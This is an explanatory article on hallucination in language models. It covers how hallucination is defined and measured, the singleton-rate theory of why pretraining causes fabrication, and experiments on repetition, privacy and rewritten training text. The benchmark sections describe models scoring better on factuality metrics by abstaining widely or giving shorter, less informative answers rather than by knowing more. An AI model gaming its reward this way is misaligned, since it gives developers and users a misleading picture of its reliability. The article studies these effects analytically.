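# Reducing hallucination in language models through training data and training objectives

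## What hallucination is and how it is counted

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a program that produces text one word at a time, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The false statements are as fluent as the true ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell them apart. Developers can train a model to hallucinate less by changing which facts the training data contains and how often they appear. They can also change the objective, the number that training raises or lowers, so that it penalizes contradictions and factual errors. Looking facts up at answer time, for instance with a web search, is a separate remedy.

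In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). None searched the web, and all three gave wrong answers without expressing doubt. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials do not match the letters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a widely used chatbot gave three different false titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

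### False to the source or false to the world

The term "hallucination" is older than chatbots, and its meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on automatic summarisation then adopted the term for any part of a summary that the document didn't support, even if that part was true.

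An answer can therefore be true but unfaithful to its source. Suppose a document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and a model answering from that document gives 1998. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), which uses this example, counts the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though 1998 is correct.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a third standard, which is whether an answer is consistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 who hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and it says Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it matches what the model learned, so Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination. They would use the term if the same model described the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that the researchers had invented. Bang and colleagues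 separate these cases because a model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less in their sense but will know no more than before.

That is a useful point, but the standard is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues themselves build their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. The benchmarks described below instead measure false claims about the world, which in practice means claims that disagree with a reference answer, Wikipedia or search results.

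### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and train the model to predict each next word from the words before it. (Strictly these are tokens, which may be fragments of words.) The probability that the model gives to a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for the successive words. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower the next-word loss, also called cross-entropy:

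$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[-\sum_i \log \hat p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big]$$

Here *x* is a passage from the training text, *p* is the distribution of that text, and *p̂* is the model. The word that actually came next adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 1/2, about 4.6 if the model gave it 1/100, and nothing if the model gave it 1.

This formula has no term for truth, so it rewards the model equally for predicting true and false sentences in the training text. As OpenAI points out, the text also has no labels to tell them apart. The main way to reduce hallucination at this stage is therefore to change the data, especially which facts appear, how often and in how many wordings.

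The result is a base model, which writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. The lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) call everything after this point post-training and list reducing hallucinations as one of its goals.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The model trains on example prompts with answers to imitate, normally with the same next-word loss, so again it is the data that changes. The choice of answers affects how factual the model is. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt and tested five factuality methods, including FLAME. For factual prompts, FLAME uses the model's own answers as the examples, so that fine-tuning does not train the model to state things it never learned.

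Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, so its effect depends on how the answers are judged. Human raters may judge by helpfulness or tone, whereas FLAME ranks answers to factual prompts by the share of their claims that a source supports.

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed pairs with answers that the model writes during training. A program or a second model gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In KnowRL, another of the five methods, a correct answer earns 2 points, an explicit refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. Developers can choose almost any rule for how heavily to penalize errors. Researchers therefore change the objective mostly in preference training and reinforcement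 learning, although they can also add terms to the losses of the earlier stages.

### Calibration

A model can attach probabilities to its statements, and calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often such statements are true. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the example of a weather forecaster, which they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

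Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave too much probability to some broad class of passages, scaling that probability down would lower the next-word loss, so training tends to correct the excess. A base model that never learned someone's birthday may be well calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, but the date it writes will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors arise even when the training text contains no errors. They also conclude that a finished chatbot should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should say "I don't know" where the base model would produce a date.

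Calibration can also apply to the confidence a model states. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence in it. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives at 75% confidence should be right. The models of 2024 fell well short of that and consistently overstated their confidence. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that the most frequent answers were the most reliable. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being correct. The models' output therefore contained some usable information about which answers were reliable. A model with well-calibrated confidence could avoid many of its errors by declining to answer whenever that confidence fell below some threshold.

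### Counting errors in short answers

The simplest tests ask questions with one short answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced by Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 of them, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it independently, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. The researchers still estimate that about 3% of the items are faulty. They also kept only questions on which at least one of four sample answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Because the questions were chosen for difficulty, a model's error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use.

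A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match, a reply is marked incorrect if it names the right player but adds that a teammate may have scored too.

AA-Omniscience, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, works in much the same way, but some differences affect the scores. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists 3,000. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, whereas the standard SimpleQA prompt contains only the question.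 AA-Omniscience also has a fourth grade, partially correct, for an accurate answer at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. A reply that professes not to know and then mentions two candidates counts as not attempted, while SimpleQA's rule would probably make it an error.

These grades yield several figures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is 50%. Its error rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is 30%. The definition of "hallucination rate" varies by source. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, which here gives 30/50, or 60%. The company also publishes a net score, correct minus incorrect answers per hundred questions, which here is 20.

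Two changes to this imaginary model show how the figures can part company:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 20 |
| Knows more, seldom abstains | 70 | 27 | 3 | 70% | 27% | 90% | 43 |
| Knows no more, abstains often | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45% | 10% | 18% | 35 |

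The model in the middle row gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original, but its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 90%. This happens because the rate measures how the model handles questions it does not answer correctly, not how many of those questions there are. In the bottom row, the rate falls by more than two thirds even though the model has learned nothing, and accuracy drops because some of the answers it now withholds would have been right.

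Real models show the same split. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported 24% accuracy for its older o4-mini and 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, so o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. OpenAI calls the error rate the "rate of hallucination", which is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Artificial Analysis's formula, applied to the same answers, gives 99% and 33%.

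A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give more wrong answers than right ones. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues measured a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, among the better results of the time, with an accuracy of 16%. Given how the rate is defined, this means the model gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

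Leaving abstentions out of the denominator has a similar effect. Amatya and colleagues ran the published KnowRL model on SimpleQA and found that it scored 5.71, compared with 2.00 for its starting point. The score rose mechanically because the model declined most of the questions and the metric excludes refusals.

### Counting errors in long answers

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, and a single grade would hide the mixture. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so they split text into atomic claims, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. They asked models for biographies of 183 people, excluded refusals, and had annotators check each remaining claim against Wikipedia. A biography's score is its factual precision, the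 share of its claims that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average score of the biographies it wrote. Min and colleagues then automated the procedure by having a language model split the text and check the claims.

ChatGPT scored 58.3% and its predecessor InstructGPT 42.5%, but these scores leave out refusals. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and InstructGPT almost none. If refusals count as zero, the scores are 50.0% and 42.3%, so about half of the original gap came from leaving out the biographies that ChatGPT declined to write. Declining may well have been right in those cases, but it is different from getting more facts right.

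Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision and ignores how much an answer contains, so a model can raise its score by writing less. They also found that claims late in a biography are less reliable than claims near the start, so stopping early should raise the score.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, address this with a measure that also counts supported facts. Their system extracts only claims that someone could check, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction, and compares each one with up to ten Google search results. If an answer has *T* claims, of which *S* have support, its score is

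$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

where *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for completeness. (An answer with no supported claims scores zero.) Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. Here is what happens, with *K* at 20, to an invented biography that gets shorter from the end:

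| | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.82 |
| First half | 20 | 17 | 85% | 0.85 |
| First quarter | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.60 |

Precision rises with every cut. F1@20 falls after the drastic cut but rises after the moderate one, even though the moderate cut removes 11 supported facts, because supported claims beyond the twentieth don't count toward completeness. The metric therefore penalizes incompleteness only when an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, and the tester chooses *K*. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, sets *K* to the median number of supported claims, a lower threshold that penalizes shorter answers less.

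Models can also learn during training to reduce their errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers, a common failure in the experiments of *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). When the researchers tried to counter this by rewarding a higher number of claims, factual accuracy fell. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) isolates the effect of length in a related task, answering from supplied documents. In a small test with 50 questions and the same documents each time, concise answers appeared better only because they had fewer claims to check.

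A claim counted as "unsupported" may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore puts the inconclusive claims in the same class as the contradicted ones, so a low score may reflect obscure truths or a poor search as well as fabrication.

Amatya and colleagues also point out that these measures credit any claim supported by evidence, even if it is irrelevant to the prompt. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that answers at length. The choices of evidence source, *K* and judging model each affected their results more than any of the five training methods did.

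## Why facts that are rare in the training data get fabricated

How often a base model makes up facts such as birthdays depends on how many of them are missing from its training data. No one can count the missing facts directly, because they aren't in the data. Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, and their solution is the starting point for the main theory of why pretraining produces hallucinations.

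### Estimating what the data leaves out

I. J. Good published the Good-Turing estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose someone reads 1,000 birthday notices picked at random from a very large pile, and 200 of them each name a person who appears in none of the others. The estimated chance that the next notice names someone new is 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

Suppose one of the 1,000 notices is set aside at random. There is a 20% chance that it is one of the 200, in which case none of the other 999 mentions the same person. The next notice from the pile would be compared with 1,000 notices instead of 999, which makes little difference, so 20% is also an estimate of the chance that it names someone those 1,000 don't mention. The method works for any distribution, even one dominated by a few celebrities, but it needs a large sample. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues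 use, the estimate has a 99% chance of falling within 19 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 notices, and within 0.6 points for a million.

For a language model, the corresponding figure is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of mentions of facts. A birthday that appears fifty times adds fifty to that total. If 20 people's birthdays are mentioned once each and 10 people's are mentioned eight times each, the singleton rate is 20/100, or 20%, even though two thirds of the people have only one mention. The rate likewise estimates the chance that the next mention is of someone new. The share of all living people whose birthdays are missing from the data could be far larger.

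### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024) connected this estimate to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule could supply, such as a post reporting that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Systematic facts fall outside the argument because a model can learn to tell, for example, that 572 is less than 120,523 without ever having seen that comparison.

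Kalai and Vempala deliberately idealize the setting. They assume that the training documents are drawn independently from one source, that each contains at most one fact, and that every fact is true. They also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are true.

The argument then takes two steps. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the source of its training text. If 20% of fresh documents state something new, about 20% of what the model writes must be new as well. But the model has no way to separate the few true unseen statements from the many false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false. For a training set of *n* documents, the full bound is

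$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

and it holds with probability at least 1 − *η*. False statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least *e*<sup>*s*</sup>, so the third term is tiny for most kinds of fact. The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample and shrinks as *n* grows. Miscalibration here concerns whole statements rather than single words. Kalai and Vempala group the statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and compare each group's probability under the model with how often its statements really occur.

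This floor is about as high as any proof could make it, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. It usually repeats a fact from the training data, and the rest of the time it picks an unseen statement at random. (It would be useless as a chatbot, but it settles the mathematical point.)

### Recognizing errors and making them

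The first theorem doesn't account for prompts or "I don't know" answers. Kalai and colleagues added both in a September 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026. They used a different approach, based on a test they call "Is-It-Valid", in which single statements must each be marked valid or invalid. Half of the statements are drawn from the true source text, and half are plausible errors picked uniformly at random.

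Any language model can take this test. Let |*E*| be the number of possible errors and |*V*| the number of valid statements. The rule is to mark a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items it marks wrongly, and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. Specifically, *δ* compares how much of the model's output lies above the 1/|*E*| threshold with how much of the real text does.

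The proof treats the two kinds of marking error separately. One is marking a false statement valid. Each false statement appears in the test with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model marks a statement valid only if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The model therefore generates any falsehood it marks valid at least twice as often as that falsehood appears in the test.

The other mistake is to mark a true statement invalid because the model gave it a probability below the threshold. If a large share of real text falls below the threshold, a calibrated model must put an equal share of its own output there. Very little of that output can be true, since there are only |*V*| true statements and each gets a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be errors.

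Anything that makes it hard to judge whether a statement is valid therefore also makes a model likely to generate errors. Base models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. A classifier that has never seen a given person's birthday can do no better than guess at random, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is near one half and err is near one.

### The bound worked out for birthdays

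To turn this into a figure, Kalai and colleagues define a model world of arbitrary facts. Each question *c* has a fixed set of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and chance alone decides which. The training text sometimes answers the question and sometimes abstains, and both responses count as valid. A question is a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. With *N* training examples, any training method produces a model that satisfies, with at least 99% probability,

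$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of singletons divided by *N*. The second term compares the number of valid responses, which is two (the right answer and "I don't know"), with the number of wrong answers to the question with the fewest. The third is a sampling term that covers the error in the Good-Turing estimate and the chance that the model guesses unusually well. The last is miscalibration again.

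If the training data doesn't contain the answer to a question, training cannot depend on that answer. The central step of the proof is therefore to imagine that the answer is chosen at random after training, when the model's output is already fixed. Whatever the model does, its Is-It-Valid marks on such questions will then be right only half the time on average.

Now take birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million training examples the sampling term is 1.5 points, and the bound is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or about 18%. The result depends heavily on *N*:

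| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (the formula gives −71%) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

At 10,000 training examples, the lower bound on the error rate is uninformative because it is below zero. It becomes positive only at about 330,000. A model trained on less data may still make many errors, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

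Kalai and colleagues again describe a model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. It memorizes every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the source text does, and otherwise guesses evenly among all the dates. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so under these assumptions the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach on birthdays is between 18% and 20.1%.

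These rates are averages that weight each question by how often it appears in the training source, so Einstein's birthday counts far more than a stranger's. The same model would therefore have a much higher error rate on a benchmark made up mostly of obscure people. The matching model answers perfectly about people it has seen once, and all its errors concern people it has never seen. The singletons matter only because their number indicates how many unseen people there are.

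### Tests with known facts

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each fact, taken from the film database IMDb, listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns controlled the singleton rate by drawing 10,000 training statements from distributions that were lopsided to different degrees. As the rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

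That is half the slope a perfectly calibrated model would give. The theory allows for this because miscalibration reduces the lower bound on the hallucination rate, and in these models miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. Bigram models also splice facts together. Suppose the training data holds two invented entries, "Adams, drama, 1994" and "Baker, drama, 2003". A bigram model predicts each item only from the one before it, so after "drama" it picks either year with equal chance, and half of the entries it writes are false. The straight line is good evidence that singletons and hallucination rise together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facts that are missing from the data.

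Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small neural models (T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large) on synthetic biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Each biography had seven details, such as a birth date, a hometown and an employer. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again produced fewer false details, and they learned faster.

They also tried to lower hallucination without changing the singleton rate, by making the models miscalibrated. For the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. In T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, hallucination fell by roughly 40%.

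The two-film example shows how repetition can help. If the training data contains ten copies of the Adams entry and one of the Baker entry, the model starts with Adams ten times in eleven and picks 1994 ten times in eleven, so only about 17% of its statements are false instead of 50%. The extra copies shift probability from the false combinations to one true statement. Ten copies of both entries would change nothing, because the proportions would stay the same. Miao and Kearns also found this in their bigram models, where the benefit vanished once they had repeated the whole training set.

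The example also shows a drawback. The true Baker entry drops from a quarter of the output to under 1%, and if a user asks about Baker, the model now gives the wrong year ten times in eleven instead of half the time. The harm was milder in the T5-Small experiment, where accuracy on direct questions stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, whereas without repetition it kept improving. The 40% cut therefore applies to text that the model writes freely. T5-Small stated a small set of true facts more often but did not learn more facts, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained this way may bring those facts up too readily.

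The result also depends on the type of model. T5 models, which use one part to read the input and another to write the output, hallucinated less at both sizes when the repetition came last. The GPT-2 models, which like most current chatbots process text from left to right in a single network, hallucinated more when it came last. They improved only when the repetition came first, by 8–10%. Repetition at both ends of training helped neither type. Miao and Kearns suggest that the difference comes from how the two designs attend to text, but they did not test this. The 8–10% figure is more relevant to chatbot developers, but it comes from small models and biographies built from four templates.

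Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) partially replicated the bigram experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, with less encouraging results. They used 2,000 invented true statements about people, foods and places, and a training sample of 200. Repeating selected statements ten times reduced hallucination only modestly, and repeating more of them did not steadily improve the result. Miao and Kearns suspect that repeating singletons would work better than repeating randomly chosen statements, but they leave that for future work.

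### How many mentions a fact needs

The ideal model in the theorem learns a birthday from one mention. Real models usually need many more, so they fail to learn many of the rare facts that are in the data, and some rare facts aren't in the data at all.

In the classic study *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took thousands of trivia questions and counted how many pretraining documents mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents containing both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and over 55% when 10,000 did.

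These counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matching documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. So a count of ten may mean three or four real statements of the fact, which is still several more than the theorem's ideal model needs.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare questions simply because those questions are harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data, and trained it again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model had already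 failed most of them.

Kandpal and colleagues expected that collecting more web pages would help little with rare facts. They compared five large text collections and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another crawl of the web would therefore mostly add pages about subjects that are already well covered, such as Dante. This is one reason researchers have tried to raise the frequency of chosen facts directly, by rewriting them in many forms.

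Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, found that how often a question's wording occurs in the training data only weakly predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They used RedPajama, a family of open models whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public, and counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from the questions and answers occur in that text. They scored the counts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On questions without a supporting passage, the counts for the question's wording reached only about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted correctness better on every test set.

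Adding the counts to that probability helped a little. It raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on the trivia questions and from 58.8% to 72.7% on another set. However, results on the second set varied widely from run to run, and a plain cutoff on the model's probability already reached 64.2% there.

This is consistent with the finding about Dante, because common words can form a rare fact. Accuracy depends on how often the training data connects the subject with the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that very frequent answers were often wrong, apparently because the model was falling back on stock phrases. Similarly, Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either one alone did not predict accuracy.

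### What happens when training suppresses rare facts

Differential privacy is a way of training that strictly limits how much any one example can influence the model, usually by adding random noise to each update. Hospitals, for example, might use it to keep a model from revealing a patient's record. A number, *ε*, measures the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stricter. The method weakens the effect of anything that appears only once or twice in the training data. In experiments that Ramesh and colleagues published in September 2026, the models made up facts where one might have expected them to leave rare facts out.

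In one experiment, GPT-J, an open model with training data ending in 2020, was fine-tuned on later Wikipedia articles and then prompted to write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised factual precision from 32.9% to 37.7%. Fine-tuning with differential privacy raised it only to 33.8% at *ε* = 16. At *ε* = 8, a stricter privacy setting, precision was 31.6%, no better than without fine-tuning.

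The gap was wider when all of pretraining was private. VaultGemma, a Google model with a billion parameters, scored 39.5% on recent science articles, against 50.4% for a non-private Google model of the same size. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training data predates those articles.

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues measured how much repetition GPT-2 needed to learn invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At *ε* = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at *ε* = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 presentations. These thresholds are approximate because there were only five facts at each frequency.

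Private training also makes models miscalibrated, but models trained this way hallucinated more. In Miao and Kearns's experiments, deliberate miscalibration reduced hallucinations because repeating training examples concentrates probability on true statements from the training data. Privacy noise instead spreads probability over more alternatives, many of them false. The theorems set a minimum error rate, which miscalibration lowers, but they don't guarantee that a miscalibrated model will come near that minimum.

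### How far the theory reaches

The theorems apply to calibrated models, which in practice means base models that have only been pretrained. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore holds that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its example is a program that answers questions using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

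A model can therefore avoid fabrication by abstaining, but a developer can't ensure that it does just by adding more "I don't know" to the pretraining text. A calibrated model abstains on a question as often as that text does, which reflects how often other writers declined to answer, not whether the model has seen the answer. Teaching the model to abstain when it lacks the fact belongs in later stages of training, though Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark scoring discourages abstention.

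Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the requirement of calibration but keep Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They show that any model that makes statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, make false ones. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid hallucination only by confining itself to what it has seen, however much data it is trained on.

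Made-up references to books and articles are harder to explain with this theory. Publications appear repeatedly on their authors' web pages, in catalogues and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet made-up references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. The theorems allow for this because they give only a minimum error rate, but something else must cause most of these errors.

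Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as a cause, since a model has to store much more than titles. Kalai and colleagues similarly blame poor models, meaning models that can't represent the task well. Their simplest example is an old-fashioned trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

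More recent evidence supports the capacity explanation and suggests that frequency matters well beyond the first mention. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models invent fewer references where the real papers are highly cited, because their details recur more often in the training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. The number of parameters and the frequency of the topic in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 of the models, from four families, and 74–94% within single families.

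Smith and colleagues compare recall to picking out a signal against background noise. More mentions strengthen the signal, and a larger model has less noise. On this account, a large model can recall a reference with a dozen mentions that a small model cannot, a difference the singleton rate does not reflect.

The assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true also fails in some fields. In chemistry, existing knowledge makes some untested compounds much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. A discovery is a true statement that the training data lacks, so it has to come from the same pool of unseen statements as a hallucination. If each plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, a model will make, on average, one false proposal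 for every discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counted how often the proposals matched results that came after the training data ended. Training sets with more singletons (examples that appear only once) consistently led to more matches. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. A developer who repeats examples or removes singletons to prevent invented biographies may therefore also make the model worse at suggesting new materials.

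## Adding coverage with rewritten and synthetic text

Crawling more of the web adds little about rare facts, so developers who want a model to know them have to supply extra text. They usually take documents that contain the facts, such as Wikipedia articles, and have a language model rewrite each one many times. Training repeatedly on the original article takes less compute and helps somewhat, but the model often can't use what it memorizes this way.

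### Why repeating one wording is not enough

In the classic demonstration, from *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2 models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and asked about the other half. The models had seen each biography hundreds of times and could recite it almost perfectly, yet they answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A larger model that saw every biography 1,350 times also failed.

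Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. Each change also helped by itself. Accuracy was 41% with five wordings in a fixed sentence order and 70% with five shuffles of the same sentences.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at successive points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the combination of birth date, university and subject, which doesn't help when a question supplies only a name. Shuffling prevents this, because the name is then the only detail that reliably comes before the employer. With five varied biographies, the classifier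 could identify nearly all the facts before the text had stated any of them.

Varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people who had only one, so a developer may not have to rewrite everything. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining raised accuracy to 86.6% even with a single biography each. Leaving this until fine-tuning was often too late. (Teaching new facts at that stage can also make a model hallucinate more.)

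These were tiny models trained on template sentences, but later work suggests the same conclusion. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement often gave approximately the right answer, but under strict marking they scored lower than models trained on varied examples.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested large commercial models for the same gap with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They count it as known if the model can answer four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to answer where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts,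 yet they could not recall 25–33% of them unless they reasoned before answering. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

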